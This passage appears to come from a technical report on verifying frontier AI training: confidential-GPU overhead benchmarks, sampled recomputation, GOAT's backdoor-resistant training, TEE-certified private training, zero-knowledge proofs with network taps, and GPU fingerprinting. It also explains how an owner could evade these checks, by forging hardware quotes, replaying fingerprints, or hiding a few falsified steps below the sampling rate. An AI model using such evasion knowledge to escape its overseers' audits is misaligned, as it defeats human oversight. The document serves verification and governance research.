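Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) multiplied large matrices on a B300, a Blackwell GPU, and reached 99.8% of the normal speed. The GPU does not encrypt what it stores in its own memory, so work that stays on the GPU runs at almost full speed. The delays occur when data or commands enter or leave the GPU.

Sending encrypted data through the bounce buffer cut the transfer speed between the CVM and the B300 from 55 to 11 GB per second. Programs normally hide transfer time by running several transfers at once or by computing while they run. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode, a program's transfers mostly run one at a time, and a copy meant to run in the background blocks the CPU until it finishes. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell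 GPUs* that only about one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, so adding threads doesn't help.

This overhead is negligible when reading a single loss value. Copying 32 bytes from the GPU took about 40 microseconds in confidential mode and 17 without it, so one such copy in a five-second training step adds less than 0.001% to the step's duration.

Launching a kernel is also slower, because the command crosses an encrypted channel. On a B200, another Blackwell GPU, Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per launch with confidential computing on and 3.5 with it off. A simulated step of text generation, with about 181 launches, took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. A CUDA graph, which records many launches so that the CPU can submit them as one, reduced the difference to 4%.

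NVLink encryption slows the traffic between GPUs. On four B200s, it cut the speed of an all-reduce, the operation that averages gradients, from 185 to 156 GB per second. That is a 16% loss, although the paper reports 10%. Very short messages took about 15 microseconds instead of 4.

### Why large batches hide some of the cost

The extra time in one step is roughly

launches × 12 µs + bytes exchanged × extra time per byte

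When a B200 generated text for eight requests at once, each step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection. Protection added 2.3 milliseconds, or about 50%, across about 185 launches. A larger batch needs about the same number of launches but gives the GPU more work in each, so Asad and Grunseid expect the overhead to fall to around 15% at the batch sizes used in production. Training steps last for seconds, so launch overhead is probably an even smaller share of their time.

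The second term depends on how the GPUs divide the work. In data parallelism, the gradient that each GPU exchanges is the same size however many tokens the GPU has processed, so a larger batch spreads the same traffic over more computation, up to the limit of the GPU's memory. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the arithmetic of every layer and have to combine their partial results many times per step. Each additional token adds to that traffic as well as to the computation, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the relative overhead.

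### Inference benchmarks

Most measurements are of inference, when a finished model answers requests. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested an H100 on a rented Google Cloud machine (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*). Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) also used the H100, and varied the batch size and input length (*Confidential LLM Inference*). Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped three models in and out of one H100, so loading them took up much of the time (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*). *EnclaveX* includes tests on the H200, a later Hopper GPU.

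Some of these papers divide the lost speed by the slower, confidential speed, which makes the loss look larger. The overheads of 62.8% and 35.0% in *EnclaveX* probably use this method too, because otherwise they would not match the paper's latency figures. The table gives every loss as a share of the unprotected speed.

| Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
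| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Language models with varying batches and inputs | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100 | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters, swapped in and out | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| One H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, batch of 1 and batch of 64 | About 39% and 26% | *EnclaveX* |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
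| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), long answers | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | The same model, short answers | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 13% | Yin and Wang |
| One B300 | Two mixture-of-experts models | 25–28% | Yin and Wang |

Software accounts for much of the variation in overhead. Standard serving programs read back the generated tokens while the GPU works on the next step. Confidential mode prevents this overlap, so the GPU sits idle during the readback. Asad and Grunseid moved the readback to a separate thread, which removed almost all of the performance loss on one GPU. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the performance gap in one B300 test by changing a single setting, though most of their figures come from single runs.

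Overhead also varies with model size. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports that, on an H100, overhead was highest for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost zero for one with 70 billion. Wang and colleagues instead found a greater performance loss with the larger of their two models. That model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so the GPU probably had less computation to hide the fixed overhead.

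Faster GPUs can lose a larger share of their performance to confidential computing, because they shorten the computation but not the data transfers. In Yin and Wang's tests, the same workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

NVIDIA claims that confidential inference runs at "up to 98%" of unprotected speed. In its own table, for a model with 397 billion parameters on a B300 system, the loss ranges from 1.0% to 7.5% and averages about 4%. These vendor figures come from software already adapted to confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid report a comparable 3% loss for a large model, but they used similar modifications. They work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, so both pairs may have a commercial interest in the technology.

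A verifier should also check a benchmark's configuration. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot off, which may not have affected speed but weakens the evidence about the GPU driver.

### Training benchmarks

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, an early study of multi-GPU training, reports that a training step on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average with confidential computing, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2.

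The number of encrypted messages explains most of this. A ring all-reduce among n GPUs takes 2(n − 1) steps, and in each of them every GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another, with an authentication tag for each. With k exchanges per training step, each GPU therefore performs this many operations:

4 × k × (n − 1)

For GPT-2, k was 142, so four GPUs gave 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704. Each GPU also processed only one example at a time, which left little computation to overlap with the exchanges. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 to a factor of 3.0 on four GPUs and 1.6 on two.

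However, the multi-GPU runs used GPU encryption programs that the researchers wrote and added to ordinary runs, because NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for this kind of training. They checked these programs against a single H100 in confidential mode, so the check did not cover data passing between GPUs. The study is therefore stronger evidence that many small messages add substantial overhead than of how much they add on current hardware.

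Asad and Grunseid later measured training on real confidential hardware, a server with eight B200s:

| Model | How the GPUs divided it | Step without protection | Step with protection | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | Tensor parallelism | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | Tensor parallelism | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | Different experts on different GPUs | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

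They attribute the extra time entirely to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Their summary gives the training slowdown as 10% to 13%, which leaves out the 24% slowdown with 8-bit numbers. Developers use 8-bit numbers to speed up the arithmetic, but much of the traffic between GPUs stays the same size. In this test the 8-bit version was slower even without protection, so a better-tuned version might behave differently.

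A 13% slowdown would add about 2.7 days to a three-week run, while the quotes that the logging protocol takes every ten minutes would take about 50 minutes in total. Nearly all of the added time for an attested log would therefore come from running the GPUs in confidential mode.

### Training across many servers

None of these studies measured confidential training on more than one server, where the overhead could be considerably higher. Gradients sent to another server have to pass through the CVMs, so they cross the slow encrypted channel between CPU and GPU at both ends.

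For a rough estimate, suppose many servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. At two bytes per number, the gradient is 82 GB, or about 10 GB per GPU. To average it across the servers with a ring all-reduce, each GPU would send and receive almost twice its share, around 20 GB. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second between CPU and GPU, so the exchange would take two seconds if data could flow at full speed in both directions, adding 13% to the 15.8-second step. Elsewhere they give a speed of only 3.5 GB per second towards the GPU, at which the exchange would take almost six seconds.

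These estimates leave out the time to encrypt network traffic. A developer could reduce the share by processing more tokens between exchanges. Software could also send finished parts of the gradient while the GPU calculates the rest, but this relies on background copies, which work poorly in confidential mode. Trusted I/O could remove the detour through the CPU once the GPU and the network card both support it. Asad and Grunseid say this support was not yet shipping for their system.

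### Where confidential GPUs are available

According to Wang and colleagues, Google Cloud offers confidential H100s only on a machine type with one H100, 26 virtual processors and 234 GB of memory. A developer training on 8,192 of these GPUs would need 8,192 CVMs, and all the gradients would have to cross the network because no two GPUs would share a CVM.

Microsoft's Azure also rents out CVMs with confidential NVIDIA GPUs, according to *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. The study lists Amazon's AWS only among the clouds that offer CVMs with CPU protection, and it does not give the sizes of Azure's machines. These offerings change often, so a developer would need to check what is currently available.

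Blackwell servers allow larger groups of GPUs. Yin and Wang describe a B300 system that can assign one, two, four or eight GPUs to a CVM, and they ran two CVMs at the same time with two GPUs each. Data moved between the GPUs in one CVM at 510 GB per second, far faster than through the bounce buffer. But a host program called Fabric Manager assigns the GPUs and sets the routes in the NVSwitches, and the attestation evidence doesn't cover the program or the routes. A developer that owns the server also controls Fabric Manager. NVLink encryption should keep the developer from altering a gradient as it moves between GPUs, but the verifier can't confirm where the traffic went.

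Vendors mostly promote confidential GPUs for inference. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how a company could run another firm's proprietary model on its own servers without being able to copy the weights. The model's owner has a clear reason to pay for that protection. A developer that trains on its own servers has no comparable reason to pay for confidential computing unless an auditor, a customer or a law requires attested evidence of the training run.

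Neither NVIDIA's posts nor the benchmark papers name a developer that trains a large model in confidential mode. A developer could do that without announcing it, so the omission is only weak evidence that nobody does.

### From one GPU to a frontier run

Among the prototypes, Chantasantitam and colleagues ran the largest attested training jobs, training GPT-2 and fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a single H100. The GPT-2 run took about 4 × 10^17 operations. The fine-tuning used about 52,000 instruction-response pairs and LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. If each pair had 250 tokens, one pass through the data would take at most 6 × 10^17 operations, so the two jobs were probably similar in size. ExclaveFL used four H100s, but only to train GPT-2.

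Asad and Grunseid's benchmark was much larger. Their dense model ran at 550 trillion operations per second, apparently on each of the eight GPUs. If so, one 15.8-second step took about 7 × 10^16 operations, and six steps would take more operations than the whole attested GPT-2 run. But they measured only speed and did not produce signed training records.

Illinois's threshold of 10^26 operations can serve as a minimum size for a frontier run. At that benchmark's speed, one server would need about 720 years to reach it. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need around 2,900 such servers, or more than 23,000 GPUs, even if communication between servers caused no delay.

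## Checks that do not depend on the accelerator's report

The signatures described so far all come from keys in hardware that the owner may control, and TEE.fail showed that an owner with cheap equipment can extract one of the most important keys. A verifier can depend less on those keys by recomputing the loss, watching the traffic between servers, or timing the GPU's memory.

### Recomputing a sample of steps

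If an auditor has the model's weights from just before step 12,000, the batch of text for that step and the declared settings, they can run the batch through the model and check whether the loss matches the logged value of 2.31. The auditor then knows what the loss should have been, so it matters little whether the logged number came from a GPU or was typed in by hand.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the run itself, so the auditor repeats a random sample. If a fraction f of the logged steps is false, a randomly chosen step is honest with probability 1 − f, and k independently chosen steps are all honest with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false step is therefore

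P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, (0.99)^300 is about 0.049, so the auditor has a 95% chance of catching the owner.

The formula does not depend on the length of the run. A three-week run with one step every five seconds has 362,880 steps, so 300 of them make up 0.08% of the computation. If the run used 1,024 servers, a single server of the same type would need about 85 minutes to repeat one step and 18 days to repeat all 300, assuming it could work through the model in parts. Checking only the loss takes about a third as long, because the auditor does not need to compute the gradients.

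Sampling works well against a script that subtracts 0.1 from every loss, since the first check would expose it. But if an owner changes only ten records to hide one embarrassing jump, 300 checks would catch the change less than 1% of the time.

The owner must also commit to the log before learning which steps the auditor will choose, and the weights for those steps must still exist. At two bytes per number, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 GB, so keeping the weights from every step would require about 290 petabytes. If the owner saves them only every 1,000 steps, the auditor has to replay an average of 500 steps to reach a random one. The 300 checks then require about 41% as much computation as the original run. The auditor can reduce this computation by naming each step just after it finishes, while the owner still has the weights.

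Recomputation mainly strengthens the fourth claim, declared training. Recomputing the loss can show that the logged value fits the declared weights and data, and repeating the full update can show that the next weights follow from them. Recomputation also makes the third claim, origin, less important. It doesn't show that the hardware was genuine or that the code was known, and it can't detect a run that the developer never logged.

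### GOAT

*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) is an early system of this kind that pairs an Intel SGX enclave with an untrusted GPU. It assumes an attacker who controls the rented machine and wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input pattern. The enclave chooses each batch, the GPU computes the gradients, and the enclave updates the weights. The enclave also queues randomly chosen steps and repeats them to check the GPU's work while the GPU continues training. If every check passes, the enclave signs a message covering the hashes of the final weights and the dataset.

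An attacker could in theory change the model with a single huge gradient, and random checks could easily miss that one step. GOAT therefore clips every gradient to a narrow range, so that an attacker has to falsify many steps and a check is more likely to catch one of them.

The enclave can also check matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work, without repeating them. To test whether A × B = C, it picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with N rows and columns, this takes on the order of N² operations instead of N³. This method made checking roughly twice as fast for one family of image models but only about 20% faster for another.

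Asvadishirehjini and colleagues report that GOAT trains 2 to 20 times faster than an enclave working alone. If each step is checked independently with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of M false steps is 1 − (1 − p)^M. In the paper's most favorable example, checking a tenth of the steps catches an attacker who falsifies five in every 100,000 with a probability above 99.9%. The formula requires 66 false steps to reach that probability, which at this rate means a run of about 1.3 million steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, with five false ones, the same checks would catch the attacker only 41% of the time.

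### Private training on ordinary GPUs

*Towards TEE-Certified DP*, from September 2026, addresses cheating by the developer, which is also the concern with a training log, whereas GOAT addresses cheating by the operator of a rented machine. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. During training, the developer clips each record's gradient and adds random noise to the total. The noise makes the model worse, so a developer that has promised privacy has a reason to leave it out.

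The system uses an AMD CVM to supervise a GPU that has no attestation of its own:

1. The GPU computes and clips the gradient for each record in the batch, then sends the average to the CVM.
2. Only then does the CVM decide at random, with probability p, whether to check the step. The GPU can't behave well just for the checks, because nobody knows yet which steps they will cover.
3. The CVM adds the noise, updates its copy of the weights and sends the GPU the random seed for the noise, so that the GPU can make the same update.
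4. For a chosen step, spare CPU cores repeat the gradient calculation in the background.
5. The CVM issues a certificate after all the checks have passed.

The researchers tested this with one RTX PRO 6000 and a CVM with 64 processors. With p = 10%, training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than unverified private training on the same GPU across eight combinations of language model and task. The researchers estimated from five timed steps that training entirely inside the CVM would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. Checks slowed an image model more, adding 13% to its training time when they covered 2% of steps and 31% when they covered 5%.

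At p = 10%, the system has a 99.5% chance of catching 50 false gradients. The researchers chose 50 as their threshold because attackers in their tests usually gained less than one point on the task's score from fewer. They don't claim that this holds for every attack. The threshold also doesn't carry over to a training log, where changing ten values might be enough to hide an afternoon of poor training results.

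The checks compare gradients rather than losses, but repeating a gradient calculation also computes the loss, so the CVM could sign the losses from the checked steps with almost no extra computation. By step 12,000, a verifier could compare the logged curve with about 1,200 loss values that no GPU could have falsified.

A larger run would strain the design in two ways. First, the CPU in these tests was eight or nine times slower than the GPU, so checking a tenth of the steps kept it almost fully busy. Frontier hardware would widen that gap, though long runs need a smaller share of checks. A CPU 1,000 times slower than the training cluster could still check about 363 of 362,880 steps, enough to catch f = 1% with 97% probability. The second, harder problem is that the CVM has to receive the gradient at every step, which takes 160 GB per second for 400 billion parameters and five-second steps.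 The language tests kept the gradients small by training only a few added weights with LoRA.

The certificate also depends on the processor's keys, so an owner who can forge a CPU quote can forge the certificate. An auditor who repeats the steps on its own machines avoids that risk.

### When honest results differ

A CPU and a GPU rarely get exactly the same answer, because computers round after every addition and the two add numbers in different orders. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

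The verifier therefore has to allow some difference, which a dishonest owner can exploit. A loose limit would let the owner shift the model slightly at every step, but a tight one would abort honest runs at the occasional step where clipping magnifies a rounding error.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* deals with this by limiting the differences that can accumulate over a run. The CVM first repeats the calculation with ordinary 32-bit numbers. If the difference is small, it accepts the step but adds the difference to a running total, and aborts the run when the total exceeds a limit. If the difference is large, it recalculates with more precise 64-bit numbers, then either rejects the step or counts it as ambiguous. It allows only a limited number of ambiguous steps. For GPT-2, the deviations an owner could get past these checks add up to at most about 9.5 fully false gradients, with a 5% chance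 that the bound fails.

These limits hold only for one pairing of GPU and CPU software, so a new type of GPU needs a new calibration. The researchers have tested the false alarm rate on only one fresh run. Matching a loss is probably easier than matching a gradient, because rounding errors in an average over millions of tokens should be far smaller than the 0.1 an owner might subtract.

### Watching the network

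A developer can avoid most rounding differences by forcing the GPUs to add in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a method that depends on this. The method combines spot checks with an independent record of network traffic. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, so the auditor would never see the weights or the model's design.

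Before training, the developer publishes a single hash of its training specification, dataset and initial weights w₀:

h = H(H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(w₀))

During training, the GPUs hash six arrays of numbers in every layer at every step and add the hashes to a chain. Meanwhile, devices called taps copy the traffic on the cables between servers, without altering it, and hash the data.

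The auditor can then challenge any step. The developer loads the stored weights, repeats the work and proves that the declared operations produce both the recorded hashes and the observed traffic. The proof covers a random sample of 4,605 numbers from an array rather than all of them. If 1% of the array's numbers are wrong, the chance that the sample misses them all is about 10^−20, by the same detection formula. That figure applies only to the array the auditor chose.

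The taps matter because all the other evidence comes from the developer, who could otherwise invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never ran. Ideally, an auditor would install and own them. The quicker alternative is a network card that signs the traffic it handles, but then the verifier again has to trust a vendor's firmware and keys.

The proofs can also include a running total of operations and fail if the total exceeds a declared limit. That would suit a legal threshold such as Illinois's, but only for the logged run.

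Much of this exists only on paper:

| Part | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable GPU arithmetic | Settings that slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2% | A faster attention calculation, and an efficient method for tensor parallelism |
| Hashing during training | A version that adds 1.6–3.3% | An optimized version, with an estimated cost of 0.5–1.5% |
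| Network taps | Commercial taps | An open, verified device that can hash 400 gigabits per second, and a fixed way to match bytes on the cable with arrays in the model |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs of inference and of LoRA fine-tuning steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters, in simplified arithmetic | A proof of the full gradient calculation for a language model in the GPU's own arithmetic |

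Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the last gap the riskiest and say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months to develop and would slow training by 2% to 10%. By their figures, proving one complete training step of a 405-billion-parameter model would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours. Proving a single layer would take three or four minutes, so an auditor would mostly challenge single layers rather than whole steps.

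The design covers only the first stage of training, on ordinary "dense" models. It does not yet cover mixtures of experts, runs across several data centers or reinforcement learning, so it could not check the mean reward of 0.64 from the earlier example. Taps also can't capture NVLink traffic inside a server. If CVMs encrypt their gradients, as the logging protocol recommends, a tap would record only ciphertext, so the agents would have to keep the session keys for later challenges.

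Another of the 13 open problems affects every kind of recomputation. Large clusters occasionally produce wrong numbers without any error message. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this happens about once per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a three-week run on 8,192 GPUs could have up to about 410 such events. If each affected one step, 300 random checks would have up to a 29% chance of hitting at least one affected step. A single mismatch therefore doesn't prove fraud, and an owner could pass off a few false steps as faults.

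If it worked, this design would strengthen origin and declared training, because the taps would tie the recorded values to data that physical machines exchanged. The proof could include the loss, since the planned operations cover its formula. The proof would also replace the second claim, known code, with evidence that the results follow the declared procedure, whatever program produced them. The first claim would gain little, because a tap can't show which chip sent the data.

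### Timing a GPU's memory

To check the first claim, that the hardware is genuine, a verifier could look for physical differences between chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a test for customers who rent a GPU and want to know whether they got the one they paid for. A small program runs on each of the GPU's compute units in turn and times reads from various places in memory. The timings form a map that depends on the chip's layout.

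The map was stable over six hours at full load on an RTX 5090. Read times typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, and every map had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. The maps also distinguish hardware generations. On a B200, which joins two pieces of silicon, reads from the far side took 30 cycles longer, while an older V100 showed no such division.

The evidence for recognizing an individual GPU is weaker. A classifier assigned all 358 compute units from two GPUs to the right chip, but the GPUs were different models, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this does not show that the method can separate two GPUs of the same model, and cite earlier studies for that. That case matters most because a training cluster contains thousands of GPUs of the same model.

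They also estimate a GPU's location from the round-trip time of network messages. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds means the machine is at most 79 km away. Measurements from 168 places put the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center. An owner can add delay but can't make signals travel faster, so the method can show that a machine is near a given place but not that it is far from one.

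A machine owner could defeat the fingerprint more easily than a dishonest cloud company could. The map is a list of numbers that doesn't depend on a secret, so an owner who has measured it once could have a modified program return it later. Alpay and Alpay say their guarantee is for cooperative hosts and does not cover firmware. Running the timing program in a measured CVM would help, but the verifier would again depend on the CPU's quote. The fingerprint would probably be most useful to inspectors, who could time the GPUs themselves at installation and on later visits to see whether anyone had swapped them.

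### Two views on existing hardware

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements disagree more about what to build around TEEs than about their weaknesses. Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* for starting with TEEs that companies already sell. The essay came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international treaty to limit AI training, but the essay may not represent the institute's position.

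The main argument is economic, that governments could build on systems companies already have a commercial reason to maintain. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use TEEs to show customers that nobody else can read their conversations with an AI model. A customer's app checks an attestation and compares it with published software, which is almost what an auditor would do. The argument is more persuasive for inference than for training, where customers aren't asking for this proof.

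Gloria Z acknowledges several gaps and considers the biggest to be that outsiders can't audit the hardware. Others are the vendors' control over the signing keys and a second CVM that nobody monitors. In a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, a hidden workload using 1% of that capacity would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's treaty, in about 116 days. It would take more than 30 years to reach Illinois's threshold of 10^26, so hiding that workload matters much less under that law.

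Gloria Z suggests narrowing these gaps through random recomputation and comparisons with power use and network traffic, which differ between training and inference. An auditor could also have a GPU run a quick calculation on weights that are reported to be in its memory. A GPU that had to fetch the weights from elsewhere would return the result too late.

Harack and colleagues assume that the parties are rival states and rely more on physical inspection. They describe two ways to record what a data center computes, one using the confidential-computing features of existing chips and the other using new network hardware that hashes all traffic. Both need a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together. The developer's machines commit to hashes of the code, weights and data, and the developer later sends the originals to the neutral site in encrypted form. The site confirms that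 they match the hashes, runs the agreed tests and releases only the results. For a training log, such a test could repeat step 12,000 and report whether the loss was 2.31, without showing the weights to anyone.

Both sides would also inspect all the relevant hardware and monitor it continuously. Harack and colleagues prefer separate verification devices to new features on AI chips, partly because older factories can make the devices. These might take only months to develop, but the cost and difficulty of installing them at scale are unclear. Harack and colleagues also suggest running the two methods in parallel, so that an owner would have to defeat both the chip vendor's keys and the network hardware.

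They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-center computation but could after about five years of serious effort. An auditor checking a single company has an easier task, because an independent firm with its own GPUs and a confidentiality agreement could replace the neutral data center.
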